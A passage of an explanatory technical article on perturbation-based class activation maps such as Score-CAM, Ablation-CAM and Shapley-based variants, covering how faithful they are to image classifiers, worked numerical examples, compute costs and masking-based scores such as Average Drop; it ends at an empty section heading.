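# Evaluating the Faithfulness of Perturbation-Based Class Activation Maps

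## What a class activation map is and what it means for one to be faithful

A class activation map (CAM) is a heatmap that shows which parts of an image led a neural network to put the image in a particular class. A developer might use one to check that a network relied on the dog rather than the lawn when it labelled a photo "dog". A radiologist might see one beside a computer's finding of pneumonia. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the technique for convolutional neural networks, then the standard image classifiers. Many variants have followed, and *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers that propose, refine or test such maps. The perturbation-based variants, Score-CAM and its relatives, make their maps by altering the image or the network and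 measuring how the class score changes. A map's value as an explanation depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which it shows what the network used for its output.

### From feature maps to a class score

A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input. Each filter responds wherever the input matches the pattern it has learned, which may be an edge in an early layer or something more like an ear or a wheel in a late one. One filter's responses to an image form a two-dimensional grid called its feature map, or channel. In late layers these grids are much coarser than the image. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a network that turns an X-ray of 320 by 320 pixels into 1,024 feature maps of 10 by 10 cells, so each cell corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide.

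The simplest design computes class scores from the last feature maps in two steps. Global average pooling replaces each feature map with its mean. For each class, a linear layer then multiplies these means by that class's weights, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. The result is the class's logit, or raw score. The softmax function turns the logits into class probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities add up to one. A class probability can therefore rise either because the class's own logit went up or because another class's logit went down.

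### The general formula, with an example

Almost every CAM for a given class has the same form:

M = ReLU(Σₖ wₖAₖ)

Aₖ is the k-th feature map, wₖ is its channel weight for that class, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Zhou and colleagues used the plain weighted sum. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) added the ReLU to keep only the features that raise the class's score. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted other things too. Software then enlarges the map to the size of the image and scales it to between 0 and 1, usually by subtracting the minimum and dividing by the range.

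A toy network has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells, no bias, and two classes. Its weights for the "dog" class are 2 and −1.

| Cell | A₁ | A₂ | 2A₁ − A₂ | After ReLU | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Top right | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The means of the two feature maps are 1.5 and 2, so the logit for "dog" is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 2 = 1. The mean of the column 2A₁ − A₂ is also 1. The two values match in any network of this design because the order of averaging and weighting doesn't matter. Before the ReLU, the map is therefore the logit (minus the bias) spread out over the image, which Chapagai and colleagues describe as a spatial rearrangement of the evidence. The ReLU breaks this equality by raising the mean of the map to 2.5.

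Now let the weights for "cat" be −1 and 1. Its logit is 0.5, the softmax gives "dog" 0.62 and "cat" 0.38, and the scaled map for "cat" is 0 in the top row, 1 at bottom left and 0.5 at bottom right. The same feature maps therefore produce a different map for each class. Scaling keeps the location of the evidence but discards the amount, so both maps peak at 1 even though the strongest cell held 8 units of evidence for "dog" and only 4 for "cat".

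Multiplying the image by the scaled map, pixel by pixel, gives the masked image. Apart from the smoothing that enlargement adds, the masked image for "dog" has its top left quarter intact, its top right quarter dimmed to 25% of its original brightness, and its lower half black. Much of the testing in this field involves running the network on such an image and recording the class probability. The network's training data contained no half-black photographs, which complicates many of the results.

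### Where the weights come from

Zhou and colleagues take the channel weights directly from the last linear layer, as in the example. The method is exact and takes little compute, but it works only on networks that have global average pooling followed by a single linear layer. Many popular networks of the time had several other layers there instead. Zhou and colleagues had to remove those layers and retrain, which in most cases lowered classification accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points.

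Grad-CAM removed this restriction. It computes the gradient of the class's logit with respect to each cell of a feature map, which is how much the logit changes per small change in that cell. It then uses the average gradient over the cells as the map's weight. In the toy network, each cell of A₁ is multiplied by 2/4 in the logit and each cell of A₂ by −1/4, so the Grad-CAM weights are 0.5 and −0.25. The resulting map is the earlier one divided by four, so the two are identical after scaling. On eight real X-rays, Chapagai and colleagues found that the two maps differed by at most 0.00002, where the peak value was about 31. The methods differ only when more layers lie between the feature maps and the logit.

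In those networks the gradient can be misleading, because it is the slope at a single point. Suppose a later layer caps a feature's value at 1. If the feature's value is 3, a small change in it doesn't change the layer's output, so the gradient is zero, but removing the feature would eliminate its whole contribution. Eshghi and colleagues describe this problem, called saturation, as a persistent weakness of gradient-based CAMs, which measure local sensitivity and not necessarily what caused the output.

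Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, added a second complaint, called false confidence. They picked feature maps at random, masked the image to show only the region each one highlighted, and recorded how far the class score rose. In their example, three feature maps had Grad-CAM weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. The one with the highest weight, which lay over the head, raised the score least.

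The example proves less than it seems to. A channel weight is the effect per unit of activation, so a feature map with a high weight and faint responses can correctly contribute less than one with a low weight and strong responses. Scaling each feature map to between 0 and 1 before masking also removes this difference in strength. The remedy is still sensible, because changing something and measuring the result is a good way to learn how a feature map affects the score. Score-CAM derives its weights from images masked in this way, and Opti-CAM searches for the weights that keep the class score high on the masked image.

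### Faithful, plausible, well placed

The standard definitions come from natural language processing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, since people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. For a similar reason, they rule out human-made reference answers, which record what the model *should* have used.

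A model can score well at detecting pneumonia in X-rays without using the lungs at all. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on images from different hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York and 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gave an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.861 for pneumonia (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A separate network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct on more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two systems. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image.

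Those heatmaps come from the hospital network, so they do not prove that any pneumonia network used the token. There is indirect evidence that pneumonia networks made some use of which hospital an image came from. When Zech and colleagues drew nearly all the pneumonia cases in the training data from Mount Sinai, AUC on the same two hospital systems rose from 0.739 with balanced data to 0.899. On a third system, it fell from 0.732 to 0.641.

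Suppose a pneumonia network relies entirely on the token. A faithful map for "pneumonia" would highlight the corner of the image where the token appears. A radiologist would find that map absurd, and it would miss every box an expert has drawn around diseased lung. A map that highlighted the lungs would look right to the radiologist and overlap the boxes, but it would misrepresent what the network relies on.

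Some shortcuts are harder to spot than this one. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, and a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. According to *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026), Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. Because the drain is in the chest, a map that faithfully shows this shortcut could still look sensible.

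Agreement with experts about location is thus a separate property, and a map that scores low on it may still be faithful. The convolutional network of Chapagai and colleagues has the simple design described above, so its map, before the ReLU, is an exact rearrangement of the logit. Yet the map's peak fell inside the radiologists' outline for only 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% for other radiologists asked to mark the same findings. Some of the misses may come from the coarse grid, and others from the network using evidence outside the outline. A well-placed map also doesn't show that the prediction is correct. At the hospital that supplied the training data, the concentration of the map on the chest separated correct findings from false alarms no better than chance (an AUC of 0.484), and at the Vietnamese hospitals it did somewhat better (0.618). A confident false alarm also rests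 on strong evidence, which usually lies in the chest too.

An implausible map can be more useful than a plausible one. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses in pictures from an image search, and Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They would have missed this bias if they had preferred maps that looked right. After they added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

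Even an exact CAM is exact only for the cells of the last layer. Each cell can draw on a much larger area of the image than the square beneath it, but enlarging the map assigns the cell's evidence to the pixels in that square, which may not have mattered. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) makes the broader objection that Grad-CAM and similar tools show a location but cannot establish a cause. Establishing a cause requires intervening on the image or the network.

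### Enough for the prediction, or needed by it

Masking part of an image can test whether the highlighted pixels are sufficient or necessary for the network's prediction. The sufficiency test masks everything except the highlighted pixels and checks whether the prediction stays the same. The necessity test masks only the highlighted pixels and checks whether the prediction changes. For an image x and a map m scaled to between 0 and 1, the sufficiency test runs the network on m × x, the masked image, and the necessity test runs it on (1 − m) × x.

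The answers can differ. In a photo of two dogs, either dog may be enough for the label "dog", so the network needs neither one in particular. If a network answers "tennis" only when it finds both a racket and a ball, it needs both, and neither is enough alone. The hospital network of Zech and colleagues was an extreme case of many regions each being enough. On average, about 36 of the 49 cells in its final grid each indicated the right hospital with at least 95% certainty. Covering the metal token would probably have changed few of the network's answers, although the token was a strong clue.

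*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines both ideas precisely. Let f(x) be the network's output on the whole image. Let f_S(x) be its average output when the pixels in a set S keep their values and random draws from a reference distribution replace the rest, and let f_∅ be its average output when such draws replace every pixel. S is sufficient, within a tolerance ε, if f_S(x) is within ε of f(x). S is necessary, within the same tolerance, if replacing only the pixels in S brings the average output within ε of f_∅. A sufficient set is not necessary when the remaining pixels also hold important evidence.

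Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, use a looser standard, in which only the top class has to stay or change. In one example, the model classifies a full photo as "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. A very small set of pixels keeps that label on top, but with a confidence of 0.04, so it is sufficient if only the label has to be preserved, but not if the probability does too. A larger set, both sufficient and necessary, reaches 0.757, more than the full image, and masking it changes the top class to "toilet seat".

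In their ladybug photo, a small set of pixels is enough for the network to predict "ladybug", but adding 10 to 20 more pixels from the same photo changes the prediction to a young newt, so showing the network more of the true image can make its prediction worse. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that reading a heatmap as a faithful account assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently. The pixels in this photo do not, so a heatmap that gives each pixel a single number cannot fully describe what the network did with them.

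Selvaraju and colleagues ran an early necessity test. They covered patches of 2,510 images, recorded the change in the class score, and compared the changes with the Grad-CAM map. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, an older gradient method, so they called Grad-CAM more faithful. The ranking may well be right, but 0.254 is a weak correlation, and it is much stronger evidence that Grad-CAM is the more faithful method than that its maps are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must lose something.

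Researchers on language models have long paired the two questions. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) score the words a model offers as its reasons by how far the class probability falls without them and, separately, by whether they carry enough signal on their own. The underlying problem is still open because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. Every test is therefore a proxy with its own assumptions, and according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the results can vary across tasks and models. For images, *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) found that different architectures often had different sufficient regions.

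The whole image is also a trivial answer to both questions. It is sufficient because keeping all of it changes nothing, and it is normally necessary because masking all of it leaves nothing to classify. The formal definitions rule this out by requiring a small set. Kelly and Chockler require that no smaller part of the set also qualifies, and the 2024 definitions cap the number of pixels. The CAM formula has no such limit, so a test that ignores size can give a map a higher score merely for covering more of the image.

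## Setting channel weights by perturbation: Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM and their variants

The sufficiency and necessity tests also work on a single channel, and Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM use them to set channel weights. Score-CAM tests sufficiency by hiding everything in the image except what one feature map highlights, then recording the class score. Ablation-CAM tests necessity by deleting one feature map inside the network and recording how far the class score falls. Both then combine the feature maps as Grad-CAM does, so only the weights differ.

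### Score-CAM step by step

Wang and colleagues build the map for a class as follows.

1. Run the network on the image and store the feature maps of one convolutional layer, usually the last.
2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the image.
3. Scale each enlarged map to between 0 and 1 by subtracting its minimum and dividing by its range.
4. Multiply the image by each scaled map, which gives one masked image per channel.
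5. Run the network on every masked image, record the score for the class, and subtract the score of a baseline image.
6. Apply a softmax to these differences, across the channels. The results add up to 1 and serve as the channel weights.
7. Multiply the original feature maps by their weights, add them up and apply the ReLU.

The softmax in step 6 runs across channels, unlike the classifier's own softmax, which runs across classes. Step 5 includes the classifier's softmax only if the recorded score is a probability rather than a logit, and this choice changes the map a great deal.

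Step 3 removes differences in strength between feature maps, but step 7 restores them by using the original maps. A channel that doesn't respond has a range of zero, so step 3 divides by zero and gives an undefined value. A published copy of the Score-CAM code from pytorch-grad-cam, a third-party library, has no guard against this. In that code, one such channel would make every weight undefined, because the softmax sums over all the channels.

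The colour of the hidden pixels also depends on whether the image is masked before or after normalisation. Wang and colleagues first normalise the image by subtracting a mean colour, then multiply it by the mask. A pixel multiplied by zero therefore takes the mean colour, a brownish grey. Masking before normalising turns the same pixel black, and the network may give a different score.

### Ablation-CAM and RISE

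Let y be the network's score for the class and yₖ its score after someone sets every cell of the k-th feature map to zero. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, give Ablation-CAM's channel weight as

wₖ = (y − yₖ) / y

In Ablation-CAM, if removing a channel lowers the score from 10 to 8, the channel's weight is 0.2. If removing it raises the score to 11, the weight is −0.1, and the weighted sum subtracts that feature map. Score-CAM cannot assign negative weights because it computes them with a softmax, which never gives a negative number.

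Dividing by y scales every channel's weight by the same factor, so it normally has no effect once software rescales the finished map. But logits can be negative, especially for a class to which the network assigns a low probability. If y is negative, the division reverses the sign of every weight, so evidence for the class counts against it. Using y − yₖ alone avoids the problem.

Unlike Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM never gives the network a partly masked image, which is an advantage. But it still has an out-of-distribution problem inside the network, because the later layers receive a set of feature maps with one missing, a combination that real images may never produce.

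RISE, an earlier perturbation method, needs no access to feature maps. As *Group-CAM* (Zhang, Rao and Yang, 2021) describes it, RISE generates thousands of masks by enlarging small random grids to the size of the image. It multiplies the image by each mask, runs the network on the result, and adds up the masks, each weighted by the class score it produced. A pixel ends up bright if the masked images that showed it tended to get high class scores.

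Score-CAM replaces the random masks with feature maps. It needs fewer masks because each one marks a region that the network responds to, but the masks no longer sample the image evenly. If fifty channels respond to the sky and two to the dog, Score-CAM tests the sky fifty times and then adds fifty sky-shaped maps to the total. The sky will dominate the total unless the dog channels get much larger weights.

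### What the softmax does to the weights

Suppose a layer has three channels, and the three masked images give class probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and logits for that class of 9, 5 and 1. This is possible, for example, in a two-class network where the other class has logits of about 6.8, 5 and 3.2.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class probability | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
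| Weight from a softmax over the probabilities | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Class logit | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Weight from a softmax over the logits | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |
| Probability divided by the sum of the three | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

If the weights are computed from probabilities, the third channel gets almost half the weight of the first, even though the model assigns the class very little probability when given the third channel's masked image. With logits, the final map is almost identical to the first feature map.

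The baseline image from step 5 makes no difference to either set of weights. Write sₖ for the score of the k-th masked image and b for the score of the baseline. The softmax gives

exp(sₖ − b) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ − b) = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

because the factor exp(−b) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator. Wang and colleagues use an input of zeros as the baseline, while Taimeskhanov and colleagues allow the original image itself. The two choices lead to identical maps.

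The limited range of a probability has a larger effect. The ratio of any two weights is exp(pᵢ − pⱼ), and two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so no weight can be more than *e* (about 2.72) times another. In a layer with 512 channels, if one channel's masked image gets a probability of 1 and all the others get 0, that channel receives a weight of 0.0053 and each of the others 0.0019. The other 511 channels together hold 99.5% of the weight.

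The resulting map is close to a plain average of the feature maps, which are the same for every class. Score-CAM with probabilities can therefore produce similar maps for "dog" and "cat", both dominated by the strongest feature maps.

Logits cause the opposite problem, because one or two channels can dominate the map. A gap of 4 between two logits makes one channel's weight about 55 (*e*⁴) times the other's. The result also depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling all the network's logits would raise the first channel's weight in the example from 0.98 to 0.9997, even though the top-ranked class would stay the same.

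### Which score Score-CAM uses

Wang and colleagues are inconsistent about how they compute the channel weights. They define the network's output as a probability distribution, and their formal definition sets each channel's weight to the increase in that output over the baseline, with no softmax across channels. Their algorithm listing instead takes the logit and applies a softmax across channels. In the text, they argue for "post-softmax" values, which could refer to the softmax over classes or the one across channels.

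Their reason is that each run of the network is separate, so logits from different masked images have no common scale. This concern is fair, because adding 5 to every class's logit for just one masked image would leave that image's probabilities unchanged but raise its channel's weight 148-fold relative to the others. In their example photo of a dog and a cat, the map for "cat" covered both animals when logits were used as weights, and only the cat when post-softmax values were used. A single photo cannot settle which recipe is better, and the example doesn't make clear which softmax they mean.

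Software libraries also differ in which score they use. pytorch-grad-cam uses the model's output, which is the logit for most classifiers, and applies a softmax across channels without subtracting a baseline. The torchcam documentation also specifies the class score before softmax, while interpretdl uses the class probability for each masked image. Taimeskhanov and colleagues apply the softmax to logits, as does *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025).

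Two papers that report "Score-CAM" results can therefore have used different methods. Comparisons with other CAMs should state whether the score was a logit or a probability, and whether a softmax was then applied across channels. Using the increase in probability directly as the weight, as in the formal definition, avoids both extremes in the table. The choice of baseline then affects the weights, because there is no softmax to cancel it.

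### Checking the weights against a known answer

A network with global average pooling and a single linear layer is a useful check because each channel's contribution to the logit is known exactly. The logit is a sum in which each channel adds its weight in the linear layer times the mean of its feature map. In the toy network from the previous section, A₁ contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3 to the logit for "dog" and A₂ contributes −1 × 2 = −2.

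Ablation-CAM measures these contributions exactly. Setting A₁ to zero lowers the logit by 3, and setting A₂ to zero raises it by 2. Ablation-CAM divides each drop by the full logit, which is 1, so the weights are 3 and −2.

Score-CAM has no equivalent formula, because the masked images have to pass through all the convolutional layers again. We assume the best case for Score-CAM, in which masking the image with a feature map leaves the network with exactly that feature map and no others. The two "dog" logits are then 3 and −2, and the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.02. The finished maps, scaled to between 0 and 1, are as follows.

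| Cell | Evidence for "dog" | CAM | Ablation-CAM | Score-CAM, logits | Score-CAM, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Top right | 2 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Bottom left | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.23 |
| Bottom right | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Score-CAM with probabilities still highlights the bottom left cell, which holds the strongest evidence *against* "dog", because it gives A₂ a positive weight instead of a negative one. Feature maps usually come out of a ReLU, so they have no negative values either. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that the ReLU at the end of Score-CAM is then redundant, because the sum can't be negative.

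Ablation-CAM also departs from the exact answer, though less obviously. It multiplies each feature map by the channel's total contribution, which already includes the strength of the feature map, so the strength is counted twice. In the toy network, the mean of Ablation-CAM's map before the ReLU is 0.5, while the logit is 1. Dividing each fall in the logit by the mean of the feature map would fix this. The results, 3/1.5 = 2 and −2/2 = −1, are the weights of the original CAM.

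The double counting can remove a region from the map. A cell with values of 2 in A₁ and 3.5 in A₂ holds 0.5 units of evidence for "dog", so it would be faintly visible in the original CAM. With weights of 3 and −2, its value becomes −1, which the ReLU sets to zero.

In *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, Jung and Oh compared such maps on ResNet-50, a standard network with this simple design. They used 1,000 ImageNet photos and measured Average Drop, which is how much class probability the image loses when masked. Grad-CAM, which matches the original CAM on this network, had an Average Drop of 15.8%, worse than the 13.2% for Ablation-CAM, which counts a channel's strength twice.

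### Dividing the score among channels or positions

Ablation-CAM's measurements are no longer exact when later layers make the channels interact. Suppose two channels each have a mean of 1 and the logit is the larger of the two means. Removing either channel leaves the logit at 1, so both get a weight of zero, although the logit depends entirely on them. If the logit is the smaller of the two means, removing either channel lowers the logit from 1 to 0, so the two contributions add up to twice the logit.

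The Shapley value, from game theory, was designed for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. Add the players one at a time in a random order and note how much the result changes when each one joins. A player's Shapley value is the average of its changes over all possible orders. For n players and a result f(S) when only the players in S take part, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

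where the sum covers every set S without player i. In both examples each channel gets 0.5, and the two values add up to the logit.

Jung and Oh treat channels as the players. With 512 channels there are 2⁵¹² sets, too many to test, so they average results over random orders of the channels. They measured agreement between repeated runs by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights are proportional. On ImageNet, the average similarity was 0.876 with a single order, 0.987 with ten and 0.99999 with 10,000. On VOC, another photo collection, a single order gave only 0.384, so an estimate from a few orders can be unreliable.

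Their practical method, LIFT-CAM, estimates the same values in one backward pass. It uses DeepLIFT, which handles saturation by replacing the gradient with the average slope between the current activation and a reference value, here zero. In the earlier example of a feature with a value of 3 and a cap of 1, the average slope is 1/3, and multiplying it by 3 gives the correct contribution of 1.

In VGG16, an older network that many of these studies use, LIFT-CAM's weights for the last convolutional layer on ImageNet had a cosine similarity of 0.980 with the Shapley values estimated from 10,000 channel orders. Two layers earlier, the similarity fell to 0.879 because the approximation has to pass through more nonlinear steps. Jung and Oh prove that LIFT-CAM's weights are proportional to the exact Shapley values for a network with a linear head. In such a network, removing a channel changes the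 logit by the same amount whichever other channels are present, so the average over orders equals the effect of removing it. Ablation-CAM gives the same result with far more computation, and both methods count the strength of the feature map twice.

*Shap-CAM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) avoids the double counting by treating each position in the grid, with all its channels, as a player. The Shapley values form the map directly, so there are no channel weights and the result is not strictly a CAM. In the toy network, setting the top left cell to zero in both feature maps lowers the logit by 8/4 = 2. The four cells contribute 2, 0.5, −1 and −0.5, which add up to the logit and match the original CAM.

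That match requires dividing up the logit. Zheng and colleagues instead divide up the class probability, which involves the softmax, and they fill absent positions with the average value of the feature map. They also have to sample random orders, 10,000 by default. On a grid of 14 by 14 positions, this requires almost two million evaluations of the layers after the feature maps.

Cai's ShapleyCAM (2025) also treats positions as players but replaces the sampling with calculus. Cai approximates the score with a Taylor expansion around the full set of feature maps, which makes it possible to work out the Shapley values with a formula. Using only the gradient gives HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that multiplies every cell by its own gradient and not by the channel's average. ShapleyCAM adds the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes. Under this approximation the value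 of position j works out as

φⱼ = g · xⱼ − ½ xⱼᵀHx

where x holds all the activations, xⱼ keeps only those at position j, g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives. The factor of one half appears because, in a random order, any other position is absent half the time when j joins.

If the later layers contain only linear steps, pooling and ReLUs, the logit is piecewise linear and its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so applying ShapleyCAM to the logit adds nothing to the gradient. The second-derivative correction also cannot detect the capped feature from the saturation example, where the gradient and the second derivative are both zero. The second derivatives matter when the score includes a softmax, and Cai proposes a new score intended to avoid the weaknesses of both logits and probabilities. Cai tested 12 networks with six metrics and found that adding the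 second derivatives usually improved the explanations.

### Variants that average, group or mix

Several methods keep the outline of Score-CAM or Ablation-CAM and change how they measure each channel's effect.

Wang, Naidu and colleagues (2020) proposed *SS-CAM* because Score-CAM maps can spread beyond the object. SS-CAM scores each channel several times with random noise added and averages the results, which is meant to reduce the influence of any one unrepresentative masked image. One version adds the noise to the feature map before masking, and the other adds it to the masked image. The noise has a standard deviation of 2, which is severe for the second version because normalised pixel values run only from about −2.1 to 2.6. In a direct comparison by class score, the two versions beat Score-CAM on 49.8% and 47.8% of images, both under half. Ten volunteers with no background in the field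 chose the second version's maps most often, which is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.

*IS-CAM* (Naidu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) averages over brightness instead of noise. The idea comes from Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. IS-CAM fades the masked image in over a number of steps and averages the class scores, so the weight no longer depends on a single brightness. In the paper's description, the mask rises from 0 to 1, but the printed formula adds each step to the sum of the previous ones. With ten steps, the last image would be 4.5 times the intended masked image. Anyone reimplementing the method has to choose between the two versions.

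Group-CAM mainly reduces computation. Zhang and colleagues weight the feature maps as Grad-CAM does, then sum neighbouring channels into 32 groups. They set the weakest 70% of cells in each group to zero and use the result as a mask. They fill hidden areas with a blurred copy of the image, because a sharp edge between visible and blank areas can itself affect the score. Each group's weight is the rise in score over the fully blurred image. Group-CAM applies no softmax across groups, so subtracting this baseline score affects the weights.

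With one group and no filtering, Group-CAM reduces to Grad-CAM. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the first few groups. On a combined score for removing and restoring pixels, Group-CAM reached 50.5 with one group, 53.1 with four, 54.2 with 32 and 54.6 with 256. However, it reintroduces the dependence on gradients that Score-CAM was meant to remove, so a saturated channel can drop out of its group's mask before any testing starts.

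*FD-CAM* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) addresses redundancy, the problem in the example where the logit was the larger of two means. If several channels carry similar features, switching off one may barely change the score. For each channel, FD-CAM finds the 5% of channels with the most similar feature maps, about 26 in VGG16. It switches this group off and records the fall in the score, then switches off all the other channels instead and records the score that remains. Averaging the two results combines a test of whether the group is necessary with a test of whether it is sufficient.

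They then mix in Grad-CAM's weights to separate classes better. In one of their photos the network gives "dog" a probability of 97.12% and "cat" 0.68%, and perturbations can hardly move a score as low as the cat's. They scale both sets of weights to between 0 and 1 and combine them as

wₖ = αₖ exp(sₖ) − 0.5

where αₖ comes from the gradient and sₖ from the switching test. The 0.5 is there to allow negative weights, and Li and colleagues chose it by experiment. Scaling to between 0 and 1 has already erased the difference between positive and negative effects, however. A channel that helps the class a little can receive a negative weight just because other channels help more.

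The FD-CAM paper's own tests suggest that the gain over Ablation-CAM is small. On the difference between the areas under the curves for restoring and removing pixels, FD-CAM scored 0.453 and Ablation-CAM 0.449. Mixing gradients with an ungrouped switch-off test scored 0.418, below both Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM (0.424). Grouping raised the mixture's score to 0.438, and the second switching test raised it to 0.453. Grouping and the second test therefore improved the score, but much of that improvement made up for what the mixing had lost.

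All methods that use channel weights apply a single number to each whole feature map, even if later layers use the map in one place but not in another. The resulting class activation maps can therefore highlight areas that the network cannot use.

### What the methods cost

The number of channels determines how much compute most of these methods need. The last convolutional layer has 512 channels in VGG16 and 2,048 in ResNet-50. The table lists the number of perturbed runs needed for one map, excluding the first run on the unaltered image.

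| Method | Runs | VGG16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | One per channel | 512 | 2,048 |
| Ablation-CAM | One per channel, later layers only | 512 | 2,048 |
| FD-CAM | Two per channel, later layers only | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| SS-CAM with 10 noisy copies | Ten per channel | 5,120 | 20,480 |
| IS-CAM with 10 steps | Ten per channel | 5,120 | 20,480 |
| Group-CAM | One per group | 32 | 32 |

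Methods that need the same number of runs can take different amounts of time. Score-CAM changes the image, so every run has to go through the whole network. Ablation-CAM and FD-CAM change only the stored feature maps, so a good implementation can skip the convolutional layers that produced them. In ResNet-50, only an average and one linear layer remain, so Ablation-CAM's weights can be computed directly from the linear layer's weights and the means of the feature maps, with no further runs. Software that reruns the full network for each channel loses these time savings.

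Zhang and colleagues timed several methods on one Nvidia 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. Each map took 0.03 seconds with Grad-CAM, 0.09 with Group-CAM, 2.46 with Score-CAM and 38.23 with RISE. At those speeds, Score-CAM would take 82 minutes for the 2,000 images that many of these studies use, and about 34 hours for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The full set would take 25 minutes with Grad-CAM and 22 days with RISE.

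Score-CAM is even slower relative to Grad-CAM without a graphics card. The benchmark on the *torch cam* project page covers ResNet-18, a smaller network whose last layer has 512 channels. On a graphics card, Score-CAM took 305 milliseconds and Grad-CAM took 3.7 milliseconds. On an ordinary processor, Score-CAM took 6.8 seconds and Grad-CAM took 41 milliseconds.

The computation required also affects which settings researchers test. Wang, Naidu and colleagues used 35 noisy copies per channel for the SS-CAM maps they displayed but only 10 for most of their measurements. On VGG16, these settings require 17,920 and 5,120 runs per image, respectively. The displayed maps and most of the published scores therefore come from different versions of the method.

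## Scoring a map by masking the image with it

The sufficiency test that Score-CAM applies to single channels can also be applied to a finished map. It compares the class probability for the masked image with that for the full image, which takes two runs of the network per image and no human annotation. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017), which refines Grad-CAM, proposed two scores of this kind, Average Drop and Average Increase. Eshghi and colleagues (2026) list both among the field's standard measures. *Opti-CAM* (Zhang, Torres and colleagues, 2023) added a third, Average Gain.

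### Three scores from two probabilities

Write yᵢ for the class probability on the full image i and oᵢ for the probability on the masked image. Over N images, the three scores, in percent, are

Average Drop = (100/N) Σᵢ max(0, yᵢ − oᵢ) / yᵢ

Average Increase = (100/N) × (number of images with oᵢ > yᵢ)

Average Gain = (100/N) Σᵢ max(0, oᵢ − yᵢ) / (1 − yᵢ)

A low Average Drop is good, and so are high values of the other two. Three invented images show how they work.

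| Image | Full image (y) | Masked image (o) | Drop | Increase | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20/0.80 = 25% | No | 0% |
| B | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0% | Yes | 0.15/0.60 = 25% |
| C | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0% | Yes | 0.05/0.10 = 50% |
| Average | | | 8.3% | 66.7% | 25% |

Average Drop counts any rise in probability as zero, so it would still be 8.3% if images B and C had kept their original probabilities. It also ignores how much of the image the map leaves visible, so a map that keeps the whole image has a drop of zero. Because the drop is relative, a fall from 0.04 to 0.03 counts as much as a fall from 0.80 to 0.60.

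Average Increase counts the images whose confidence rises, regardless of the size of the rise. It would still be 66.7% if B and C had each risen by only a millionth. Average Gain measures each rise as a fraction of the largest possible rise, but it counts every fall as a gain of zero, so the average would stay at 25% even if image A's confidence dropped to zero. Dividing by the largest possible rise also magnifies tiny changes when confidence is already close to 1. A rise from 0.999 to 0.9995 is a gain of 50%, the same as image C's.

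Chattopadhay and colleagues also reported the share of images on which Grad-CAM++ had a smaller drop than Grad-CAM. This measure compares the two methods but doesn't show how well either performed.

### One name, several formulas

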